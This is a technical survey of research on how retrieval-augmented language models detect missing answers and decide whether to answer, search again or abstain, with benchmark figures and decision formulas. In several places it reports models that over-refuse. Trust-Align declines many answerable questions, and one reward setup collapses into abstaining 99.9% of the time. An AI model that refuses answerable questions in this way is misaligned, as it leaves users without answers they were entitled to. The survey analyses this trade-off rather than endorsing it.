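Qwen3.5 27B was the most accurate of the 40 configurations on answerable questions but abstained on barely a third of the unanswerable ones, so a developer who chose a model by accuracy alone would get one that answers most questions it should decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the reverse problem, declining about one in five answerable questions. For example, when a player asked which mob (a creature in the game) would scare off a cave spider, the model replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage stated that cave spiders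 are afraid of armadillos.

Gemma 4 31B had checked the draft questions for the test, but this doesn't seem to have contributed much to its high score. The checking might have left mainly unanswerable questions that Gemma recognizes easily. However, Gemma also abstained on 82–85% of the unanswerable questions in three pilot sets that a different model had checked.

The search missed the source passage for 9% of the answerable questions, but the average configuration declined only 2.7% of all answerable questions. Models must therefore have attempted at least two-thirds of the questions whose source passage was missing. Thakur and colleagues count these attempts as proper behavior, because the model may know the answer or find it in another passage. A developer who wants answers only from the documents would count many of them as missed detections.

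Thakur and colleagues tested no Claude models and only the smaller versions of GPT and Gemini. The newest model they tested came out in April 2026. The results are good evidence about open models that a company might run itself, but weaker evidence about the leading models at the end of 2026.

### More text, fewer abstentions

Thakur and colleagues found that searching more than once made models worse at recognizing a gap. With up to two extra searches, abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

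One question was about the "distinct archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the wiki's cutoff. It has twelve, which depend on the block it has absorbed. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, invented three. With one search, it found nothing about the creature and correctly abstained. When it could search again, it found the page on the Magma Cube, answered that this was another name for the Sulfur Cube, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

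The example suggests that the extra searches found a closer near match, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. In each extra round, the model wrote new search queries, received up to five more passages, and judged whether the context was sufficient. Any of these steps could have made it more likely to answer.

In one comparison, 11 models abstained on 56.8% of unanswerable questions with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searching. Doubling the passages alone produced a little under half of the total drop, which gives some idea of how much the additional text matters.

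In a separate run with eight models, increasing the number of passages from one to ten lowered average abstention from 58.5% to 49.9% and raised accuracy from 54.7% to 72.2%. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first few passages. Going from five to ten raised accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowered abstention by 2.5 points, so the last five passages were of little benefit to these models.

Improving the search had a similar effect. Across 12 models, average abstention was highest (59.4%) with plain keyword search, which also gave the lowest accuracy (about 66%). With the default mix of keyword and embedding search, abstention was 54.7%. Adding a reranker and a model that rewrites the query lowered abstention to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%.

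All 12 models abstained less with both additions than with the default search, but only 3 of the 60 single-model comparisons between pipelines were significant. The models also answered the same 300 questions from nearly the same passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. Still, the direction makes sense, because a search that is better at finding answers is also better at finding convincing near matches when the documents don't contain the answer.

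### Does retrieval raise or lower abstention?

Joren and colleagues found that several models abstained much less often with retrieved text than without it, which seems to contradict the Minecraft results. Separating the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones resolves most of the conflict.

Joren and colleagues used questions that have answers, so part of the drop in abstention they found came from searches that found the answer. Abstention also fell on the answerable Minecraft questions, from 9.4% without retrieval to 2.7% with one search. It rose only on the unanswerable ones.

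The mix of questions can therefore decide which way the overall rate moves. If a share $u$ of the questions is unanswerable, the Minecraft averages give these overall abstention rates:

$$\text{without retrieval: } 9.4(1-u)+17.1u,\qquad \text{with one search: } 2.7(1-u)+56.4u.$$

The two are equal when $u$ is about 0.15. With the same behavior, the models would appear to abstain less after retrieval on a test with a smaller share of unanswerable questions, and more on a test with a larger share.

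The mix cannot explain everything, because the studies also started from very different levels. Without retrieval, two of the models in Joren and colleagues' study abstained on most or all of the questions, compared with 17% of the unanswerable questions in the Minecraft test. Retrieval cannot raise the abstention rate of a model that already abstains on every question. The prompts may explain much of this difference, since Joren and colleagues may have told models without retrieval to use only search results, whereas Thakur and colleagues told them to use their own knowledge.

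In the Minecraft test, a model that declined to answer without retrieval had to reply "I do not know the answer," while with retrieval it had to reply "The provided context does not contain the answer." A model may give the second reply more readily because it attributes the refusal to the documents rather than to the model's own ignorance. The retrieval prompt is also ambiguous, because the model must refuse if the context "or your own knowledge" lacks the answer, which could mean either source or both. Some of the rise from 17.1% to 56.4% may therefore come from the wording, but Thakur and colleagues did not test how much.

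The subject of the questions probably matters too. Without documents, a model asked about copper horse armor has no sign that its knowledge lacks the item. A page that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armor provides that sign, but a page about a film's cast doesn't when the question is about an actress's later career. The drug study by Rayeed and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since models abstained more with a page that never mentioned the disease than with no page, and less when the page named its broad category.

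The age of the models seems a less likely explanation. The two studies tested different models, but retrieval raised abstention in nearly every model family that Thakur and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.3 from 2024.

The two findings are therefore compatible, since some relevant text can help a model recognize that the answer is missing, compared with no text, and further text that resembles an answer can undo the benefit. This does not explain why Gemma, as Rashtchian and Juan report, gave far more wrong answers with insufficient context than with none. To settle that, someone would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without insufficient passages, using the same refusal sentence both times.

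### Size, age and thinking

Among the 20 open models in the Minecraft test, larger models tended to answer more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60), but size had no significant correlation with abstention (−0.24). With only 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Muhamed and colleagues also conclude that scale doesn't help, but their figures show larger models refusing better in some families. These gains start from a very low level. On single-passage questions, the 70B version of Llama 3.1 was about three times as good at refusing correctly as the 8B version. OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, improved from 5.1% to 19.3% between its smallest and largest versions. Only the Qwen 1.5 models stayed low at every size.

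The 27 models in the Minecraft test came out between December 2024 and April 2026, and their release dates had no significant relation to abstention. If premise denials count as abstentions, however, newer models score significantly higher (a correlation of 0.47). These newer models were less likely to accept an unfamiliar item, but they often rejected it outright when they should have admitted that they didn't know.

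Thinking has a similar effect. Without retrieval, turning it on significantly lowered abstention in 8 of the 13 models that allow the choice and significantly raised it in none, with an average drop of 14 points across all 13. Thakur and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question with and without thinking, and found that thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. If denials count as abstentions, the average drop disappears. A plausible explanation is that the model's reasoning moves from "I have never come across this item" to "this item does not exist", but the experiment recorded only the final replies.

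With retrieval, the average effect of thinking on abstention was close to zero because the six Qwen3 models abstained 11.6 points more often with thinking and the other seven models abstained 11.6 points less often. A developer can't assume that thinking will help or hurt, and has to test it with the model and search being used.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that training models to reason at length lowered abstention by 24% on average. The datasets include questions with false premises, outdated information, missing details and answers that nobody knows, so the average does not show how much abstention would fall when retrieved passages lack the answer.

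Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern when they compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on questions from AbstentionBench and grade-school math problems with one quantity removed. The reasoning versions had a much wider gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going.

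People in the same study recognized unanswerable questions better than any of the reasoning models did. The comparison somewhat favors the people, who first saw examples of both kinds and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". The models were warned that information might be missing, but they had to point out the problem themselves in an open-ended reply.

### Training and prompting models to abstain

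Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. In the Minecraft test, this training raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. It also made the model decline more than half of the answerable questions, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7B version changed similarly.

Thakur and colleagues point out that the Minecraft test lets models use their own knowledge, which Trust-Align was trained not to do. This difference can explain only a small part of the damage, because the search retrieved the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B also declined many questions it could have answered, since the original Qwen model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions where Trust-Align 3B abstained.

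A third model, Abstain-R1 3B, did better. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones, but its developers supply it with a special prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave that prompt to the original Qwen model, it abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. The prompt alone produced 40 of the 52 points of improvement in abstention, without any training.

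Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded small reasoning models for stopping once they had worked out whether a problem was missing information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept most of their ability to answer. The questions involved no retrieval, so it is unclear whether the method would work when the prompt contains a passage that nearly matches the question.

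#### Prompts compared with search components

Peng, Choubey and colleagues compared 27 combinations of embedding models, search methods, rerankers and query rewriting, with GPT-4o writing every answer. They gave each system 500 answerable questions and 600 unanswerable requests from their six categories, and graded whether each reply to an unanswerable request was acceptable. When the documents lack the answer, a reply is acceptable if it is a refusal or a statement that the data are insufficient.

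No combination was best on every dataset. On documents from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of acceptable replies ranged from 43.0% to 59.3%, and the three best systems overall were different from the three best on Musique. With 600 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so many of the differences mean little.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Peng, Choubey and colleagues compared the default prompt with two others. One listed problems to look for, such as unclear questions and false assumptions. The other told the model to use only the context and to decline if the context contained no answer.

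| Documents and prompt | Acceptable replies, unanswerable | Correct answers, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, default | 49.0% | 88.4% |
| TriviaQA, list of problems | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| TriviaQA, only the context | 82.3% | 74.8% |
| Musique, default | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Musique, list of problems | 85.8% | 44.0% |
| Musique, only the context | 88.0% | 16.0% |

The list of problems seems the better choice, especially for Musique, where the context-only prompt reduced the number of correct answers by two-thirds. But the list covers the same categories as the test, so it may have worked partly by revealing what the test contained.

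With the default prompt, GPT-4o already gave acceptable replies to 81–83% of the out-of-database requests on three of the four document collections, which left little room for improvement on missing answers. Most of the improvement must have come from other categories, such as requests for a photo from a system that handles only text.

A combined score in the same study exaggerates the benefit. It weights correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable replies at 0.3. For Musique, the paper reports 62.78% for the default prompt and 86.54% for the list of problems, a gain of about 24 points. The formula actually gives 52.8% and 56.5%, a gain of under 4 points.

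Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied acceptably to 95–97% of out-of-database requests in this test, compared with 81–85% for GPT-4o. But on Musique it attempted only 55.4% of the answerable questions, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but it still matters to test both answerable and unanswerable questions.

#### An older test with the same trade-off

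Experiments on NoMIRACL, a set of search questions in 18 languages, show more clearly the trade-off between catching unanswerable questions and still answering the answerable ones. In 2024, GPT-4 gave the best balance but still missed 35.5% of the unanswerable questions. Mixtral missed only 17.4% but wrongly declined more than 40% of the answerable ones. Language could matter as much as the choice of model, since GPT-3.5 missed 25% of the unanswerable questions in Swahili and 95% in Bengali.

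Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt on Mistral 7B. The table averages the results over all 18 languages.

| Prompt | Missed detections | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Describes the model's role as an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% |
| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Asks for an explanation first | 30.3% | 33.8% |

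The two error rates total 64 to 68 points in every row. The changes made the model more or less willing to claim that an answer was present, but hardly any better at recognizing one. Training on the test's own development questions didn't solve this either, as Llama 3 8B had fewer false refusals but more missed detections, and Mistral 7B got worse on both.

### Detecting a defect and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model must either answer or give a code for the defect that prevents an answer. They tested more than 30 model versions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% with several passages. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score with several passages, at 47.4%.

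*RefusalBench* counts a refusal as correct only if the model gives the right code for the reason, so its scores understate how well models decline and are not comparable with the Minecraft rates. For example, a model fails if it declines over contradictory passages but gives the code for missing information, even though it gave the user no wrong answer.

When given one passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it named the right defect in only 54.1%. It also wrongly refused over 60% of the answerable cases. Those cases contain mild defects, and GPT-4o had answered all the original questions correctly, so this figure does not mean that it declines most ordinary questions.

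More cautious models had more false refusals and fewer missed refusals, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. The other tests showed the same trade-off, but here it appears across different models.

Missing information was among the easier defects for models to identify, as it was for Peng, Choubey and colleagues. Part of this success may come from overusing that label. When given one passage, models used it in 25% of their predictions, although it was the right label for only about one case in nine. Models could almost never classify questions at the wrong level of detail, such as the one about a city's average income, and often labeled these as missing information too. That mistake is harmless in a system that only has to decide whether to answer.

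When models were given several passages, the main change was that they answered questions they should have refused. Muhamed and colleagues did not test a live search, so they can't show how often one would return such passages.

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of thinking improved its refusals by less than one point. The models were also overconfident, reporting the highest possible confidence for more than 73% of their predictions, though only 40–69% of the predictions were correct.

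### What automated graders add

Most of these studies use language models to grade at least some of the replies, and the graders make mistakes. The size of this problem depends on the grading task. NoMIRACL avoids it by having models reply with one of two fixed phrases, which a program can compare with people's judgments of the passages.

In the Minecraft test, a smaller Gemma model sorted replies into abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers. On 70 replies that three students also labeled, its labels matched the majority's 96% of the time. The students agreed with one another only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mostly about replies that first declined to answer and then denied that the item existed. Thakur and colleagues count these replies as denials, and the students mostly did too, but two other language models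 often labeled them as abstentions. Qwen3.5's score doubles when denials count as abstentions, so the grader's instructions affect the results more than its occasional mistakes do.

Judging whether a reply is acceptable is harder. The graders that Peng, Choubey and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers on only 81–84% of 150 replies. Errors of this size don't just add noise. If a grader mislabels a share $e$ of the acceptable replies and the same share of the unacceptable ones, a system whose true rate is $p$ gets an expected score of

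$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e=e+(1-2e)p.$$

With $e=0.16$, a true rate of 90% is measured as 77%, and a true gap of 10 points between two systems shrinks to about 7. Good systems therefore look worse and more alike than they are. The correction is only approximate, because a real grader is unlikely to make the two kinds of mistake equally often.

Models that grade accuracy also differ in strictness. Thakur and colleagues used three graders from different model families, whose average scores for the same answers differed by up to 12 points. The graders ranked the models almost identically, so averaging their scores gives a fair comparison within the study, but scores from different studies can't be compared directly. Two graders favored models from their own family, by 1.0 and 1.8 points. In the single-passage part of *RefusalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 both graded the replies and ranked first. Possible bias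 toward itself is more of a concern for its answers than for its refusals, which only had to match a code.

Unfinished replies can also distort a score. Thakur and colleagues left a reply out of the abstention and attempt rates if the model used up its 16,000 tokens before giving a final answer. These were only 1.9% of all replies, but they were concentrated in a few thinking models. For Qwen3.5 35B with one search, they could compare thinking with no thinking on only 162 of the 300 unanswerable questions. The model's 38.9% abstention rate with thinking therefore leaves out many of the questions on which it reasoned longest, and its replies to those could have raised or lowered the rate.

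## From a detector's score to a decision: answer, search again or abstain

A detector gives each question a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system stops answering. That choice affects both coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out that neither selective accuracy nor coverage is enough by itself. A system can have perfect selective accuracy by answering only one easy question in a thousand, or full coverage by answering everything, even if many of its answers are wrong.

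*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) gives an example of how the two trade off. On an adversarial set of search questions, its system was right 52.6% of the time when it answered everything, 62.0% after it dropped the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence, and 78.0% when it answered only half. For 1,000 questions, those percentages come to:

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
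| 1,000 | 526 | 474 |
| 800 | 496 | 304 |
| 500 | 390 | 110 |

The first 200 refusals withhold 30 correct answers and 170 wrong ones. The next 300 withhold 106 correct answers and 194 wrong ones, so they lose about three times as many correct answers per wrong answer prevented as the first 200 did.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a bad answer. Qiu and colleagues count every answer that the context does not support, even if it is correct. Joren and colleagues count only answers that differ from the reference answer. The same system can therefore have quite different curves under the two definitions.

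### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. That is more than zero when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose a correct answer gains one point and abstaining gains none. If a wrong answer loses one point, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three points, and to 90% if it loses nine.

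*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the same rule in tests. The instructions would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) When wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is zero and guessing is always the best policy, with or without a search. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined score answers this way.

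The rule needs the probability that the answer is correct, but a detector of missing answers estimates something else, the probability $s$ that the context is sufficient. To get from one to the other, a developer needs the model's accuracy with sufficient context, $a$, and with insufficient context, $b$:

$$p=sa+(1-s)b,\qquad\text{so answer when } s>\frac{t-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with sufficient context, and the threshold $t$ is 0.5. On trivia, where it might be right 40% of the time with insufficient context ($b$ = 0.4), it should answer whenever $s$ is above 0.2. On a company's internal records, where $b$ might be 5%, it should answer only when $s$ is above 0.53. A detector threshold that works on trivia would therefore be far too lenient for the company's records.

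If $b$ is higher than $t$, the system should answer regardless of the detector's score. GPT-4o is 61.4% accurate on Musique questions with insufficient context, so refusing them is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 1.6 times the reward for a correct one.

All of this assumes calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct are correct. Models' own ratings are often much too high, so developers usually set the threshold on labeled questions held back from training. *BalanceRAG* (2026) does this for a system that first tries to answer without retrieval and then with it. It chooses the two thresholds together and gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate among the questions answered.

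Guarantees of this kind require a fair amount of data. Even a system that makes no mistakes in testing has to answer 59 questions before the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 5%. The guarantees also hold only while users keep asking questions like those in the labeled set.

### How common unanswerable questions are

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and declines every one that its detector flags. The detector catches 90% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 10% of the answerable ones. The table compares a service where 200 of the questions are unanswerable with one where 20 are.

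| | 200 unanswerable | 20 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions caught | 180 | 18 |
| Unanswerable questions missed | 20 | 2 |
| Answerable questions refused | 80 | 98 |
| Total refused | 260 | 116 |
| Total answered | 740 | 884 |

In the first service, the detector is clearly useful. It cuts the share of answers given to unanswerable questions from 20% to 2.7% (20 of 740), and more than two-thirds of the refusals are right.

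In the second, 98 of the 116 refusals are mistaken. The detector is as good as before, but it now refuses more than five answerable questions for every bad answer it prevents.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of answerable questions it wrongly flags. If the model gets every answerable question right and every unanswerable one wrong, refusing the flagged questions pays when

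$$c>\frac{f(1-u)}{ru}.$$

This works out to 0.44 for the first service and 5.4 for the second. A tool that suggests drug doses might well meet the second condition, but a game assistant probably wouldn't.

A developer therefore needs to estimate $u$ before choosing a threshold, for instance by labeling a random sample of real questions. In many test sets, about half the questions are unanswerable, and a threshold tuned on one of these sets will cause too many refusals in a service where such questions are rare.

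Bayes' rule can correct a detector's score when unanswerable questions are rarer in a service than in the test set. Suppose a detector was calibrated on a test set in which half the questions were unanswerable, and it gives a question an 80% chance of being unanswerable, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of the service's questions are unanswerable, the corrected odds are 4 times 0.02/0.98. That is a chance of about 7.5%, too low to justify a refusal in most services. The correction assumes that answerable and unanswerable questions each have the same distribution of scores in the service as in the test set.

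### Combining sufficiency with the model's confidence

Models answer many questions correctly even when the context is insufficient, so Joren and colleagues did not want to refuse all such questions. Their method, selective generation, combines a label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's own confidence in its answer.

The label comes from FLAMe, the smaller of their two judges. To measure an open model's confidence, they sampled 20 answers to each question and then asked the model several times whether an answer was correct. This would have cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

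A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Let $z$ be 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not, and let $k$ be the model's confidence:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 z+\beta_2 k)}}.$$

The system abstains if this probability is too high. Both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ should be negative, since sufficient context and high confidence each make an error less likely. In effect the system has two confidence thresholds, and the one for sufficient context is lower by $\beta_1/\beta_2$. A very confident model can still answer when the context is insufficient.

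The method does not change the answering model, so it also works with commercial models, and a developer can adjust the threshold at any time.

On HotpotQA, using the sufficiency label with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B in the range where accuracy was highest, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage.

For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence alone was enough to predict most of the errors.

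The label may also have been inaccurate, since FLAMe judged each context in chunks and could miss an answer whose facts were spread across several chunks. Joren and colleagues did not test this, but a judge that processes the whole context at once would be worth trying before abandoning the label.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer who can retrain the answering model might not need a separate detector. Joren and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. In one version, they trained the model to give the correct answer to every question. In two others, they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", in one at random and in the other only where the context was insufficient. The table shows how often each model then abstained when given retrieved text.

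| Training targets | Llama, Musique | Llama, HotpotQA | Mistral, Musique | Mistral, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.6% | 40.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 "I don't know", at random | 37.2% | 28.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 400 "I don't know", insufficient context | 38.8% | 30.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Every trained model abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the untrained one. Compared with training on answers only, including "I don't know" restored some of the lost abstentions. It also slightly reduced Llama's rate of wrong answers but raised Mistral's, from 68.6% to about 75% on Musique.

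The training data may explain why. The judge rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique test questions. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 of the 2,000 lacked sufficient context, and only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target. The model would have been trained to answer the other 700 without sufficient context.

#### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model to make this decision. The model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, abstaining never scores higher than answering. The obvious fix is to reward abstaining more than a wrong answer but less than a correct one.

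*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for abstaining on search agents, which are models that can run several searches before they reply. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When Qwen2.5 7B was trained from scratch, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain 99.9% of the time, because early in training abstaining was an easier way to earn reward than learning to search.

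A model that had first learned to search from examples did not collapse in this way. But it lost many correct answers when the reward for abstaining was larger, so Zhang and colleagues made the reward depend on the question. They estimated the probability $p$ that an ordinary trained agent would answer each training question correctly, and set the basic reward for abstaining to $1-p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.2$, the basic reward is 0.02 for a question the agent gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. The program lowers the reward if the model starts abstaining more often than expected.

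The table gives the results per 1,000 questions, calculated from averages over three test sets.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 426 | 133 | 441 |
| Set for each question | 529 | 279 | 192 |

#### Better judgment or only more caution?

A model can give fewer wrong answers simply by answering fewer questions. Finding out whether training has improved its judgment therefore requires comparing models that give about the same number of wrong answers.

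In the table above, the fixed reward of 0.2 and the reward set for each question led to almost the same number of wrong answers, 273 and 279, but the second gave 41 more correct ones. This is a modest improvement, and the 41 may be somewhat too high because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ and highlighted the best. All the test questions had answers, so the study shows when the agent recognized its own failures but doesn't test whether it could recognize a gap in the collection.

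Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *GRACE*) trained models directly to judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient. They replaced the supporting passages in half of the training examples with distracting ones. The model earned most of its reward only if it first classified the evidence correctly. The table shows results on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, before and after training.

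| Model and test | Correct on answerable questions | Recognized insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |

The QASPER results are the best evidence here that training can improve the trade-off. After training, Llama recognized insufficient evidence more than twice as often, and its performance on answerable questions barely dropped. On HotpotQA, the same training made Llama less cautious. Qwen gave 6 more correct answers there and recognized insufficient evidence in 11 more cases, but these gains are too small to mean much from a single training run.

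These models did not always abstain in the strict sense. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a success if it warned that the evidence was insufficient, even if the model then offered an answer from memory.

#### GracefulRL

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why rewarding a model for abstaining so often leads it to always abstain. Once a model abstains almost every time, it makes so few attempts that training provides almost no information about when an attempt would succeed.

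Their method, GracefulRL, uses a different training objective. A correct answer is worth 1, an abstention $v$ and a wrong answer 0, so a model that maximized its average reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded $v$. (This puts $v$ on a different scale from the cost $c$ used earlier: a $v$ of 0.8 corresponds to a cost of 4.) Instead of the average reward, GracefulRL maximizes

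$$(1-v)\log P(\text{correct})+v\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr).$$

The first term falls without limit as correct answers become rare, which pushes the model to keep trying, even on questions it will probably get wrong. If a model has a chance $q$ of answering a question correctly when it tries, the objective is highest when it always tries for $q\geq v$, and tries with probability $(1-v)/(1-q)$ otherwise. With $v=0.8$, a model that maximized the objective would still try a quarter of the questions on which it had only a 20% chance of being correct.

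Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on math problems with five values of $v$, each paired with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from the AIME, a US math competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model had clearly learned which problems it was likely to get wrong. But these figures imply that at most about two-thirds of the answers it still gave were correct, well below the 80% target set by its reward.

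The experiments covered math, mazes and the game Minesweeper, but not retrieval. Arora and colleagues also ran the math-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing context. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at $v=0.2$ to 0.677 at $v=0.8$, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3 4B model. However, 44.7% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on every question in a set with that proportion would score about 0.62. The math training may have partly carried over, but this score is weak evidence that it did.

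A fixed reward mostly makes models more cautious, while training on how difficult each question is or whether its evidence is sufficient can also make their decisions more accurate. The gains are uneven, so a developer should first check whether a prompt or a new threshold works as well. Some models tuned to abstain, such as Trust-Align, lose a large share of their correct answers.

### Searching again

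If a fact is missing from the context but present in the collection, a model that abstains misses an answer it might have found by searching again. A detector can help with that search if it identifies the missing fact.

Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small judge to do this. Suppose the question is in which country the director of *Home Alone* was born:

1. The first search finds that Chris Columbus directed the film, but not where Columbus was born.
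2. The judge labels the evidence insufficient and fills in a short form, with "Chris Columbus" as the target and "country of birth" as the missing attribute.
3. A program adds those words to the original question and searches again.
4. Another model picks out the useful sentences from the new documents, copied word for word, and adds them to the evidence.
5. The judge checks the evidence again. The loop runs for at most four searches.

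With keyword search, the system's answers exactly matched the reference for 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 32.7% for the best earlier method tested with the same search and answering model. Without the judge, the score fell to 27.5%. On TriviaQA, where one document is often enough, the gain over the earlier method was only 1.3 points. The repeated searches raised the average time per question from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds.

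The judge was very cautious. The search found every document needed for the answer in 45.3% of cases, but the judge called the evidence insufficient in about 70% of those. Some of these verdicts may be right, since the judge received only the extracted sentences and a crucial one could be missing. When the search had missed at least one needed document, the judge wrongly called the evidence sufficient in about 12% of cases.

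A judge that gives a negative verdict on most of the questions the system could answer is tolerable when that verdict only triggers another search, which takes a fraction of a second. It is a very poor basis for deciding when to abstain, because the system would then refuse those questions. A developer who uses one detector for both decisions should give each its own threshold.

The Google system that Rashtchian and Juan describe works similarly. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions during a hospital stay. The first search finds only the medications and diet. A model that checks for sufficient context compares the question, the retrieved text and a draft answer, and identifies allergic reactions as missing. The system then searches for terms such as "rashes" and "adverse events" and finds the information.

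Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. On factuality tests, it was up to 34% more accurate than standard RAG.

Neither study measured abstention. All the questions had answers, and Li and colleagues' system still answers when it runs out of searches. In the hospital example, if the patient had no allergic reaction, the records might not mention one, and no further search could fill that gap.

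#### When more searching hurts

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Allowing the models up to ten searches raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, so for most models the harm from searching is smaller than the headline figure.

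In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini, researchers raised the limit on searches from 0 to 19. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search, and accuracy leveled off after about seven. Abstention kept getting worse, and the cost kept rising.

No document could have answered the questions in this study. Some were about the future, such as who will be the US president in 2075, and others had false premises or left out necessary details. Searching cannot help with such questions, but it may find a missing fact, so the study is stronger evidence about when to stop searching than about whether to search again. The Minecraft test did use facts missing from a collection, and there too repeated searching lowered abstention while barely improving accuracy.

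Telling models that they could abstain helped them more than searching harmed them. Across six models, adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. Adding documents that said certain questions have no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked those documents too low.

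#### Deciding when to stop

The choice between searching and abstaining can use the same points as before. Suppose the system would otherwise abstain. Let $g$ be the chance that another search leads to a correct answer, $h$ the chance that it leads to a wrong one, and $k$ the cost of the search. Searching again pays when

$$g-ch>k.$$

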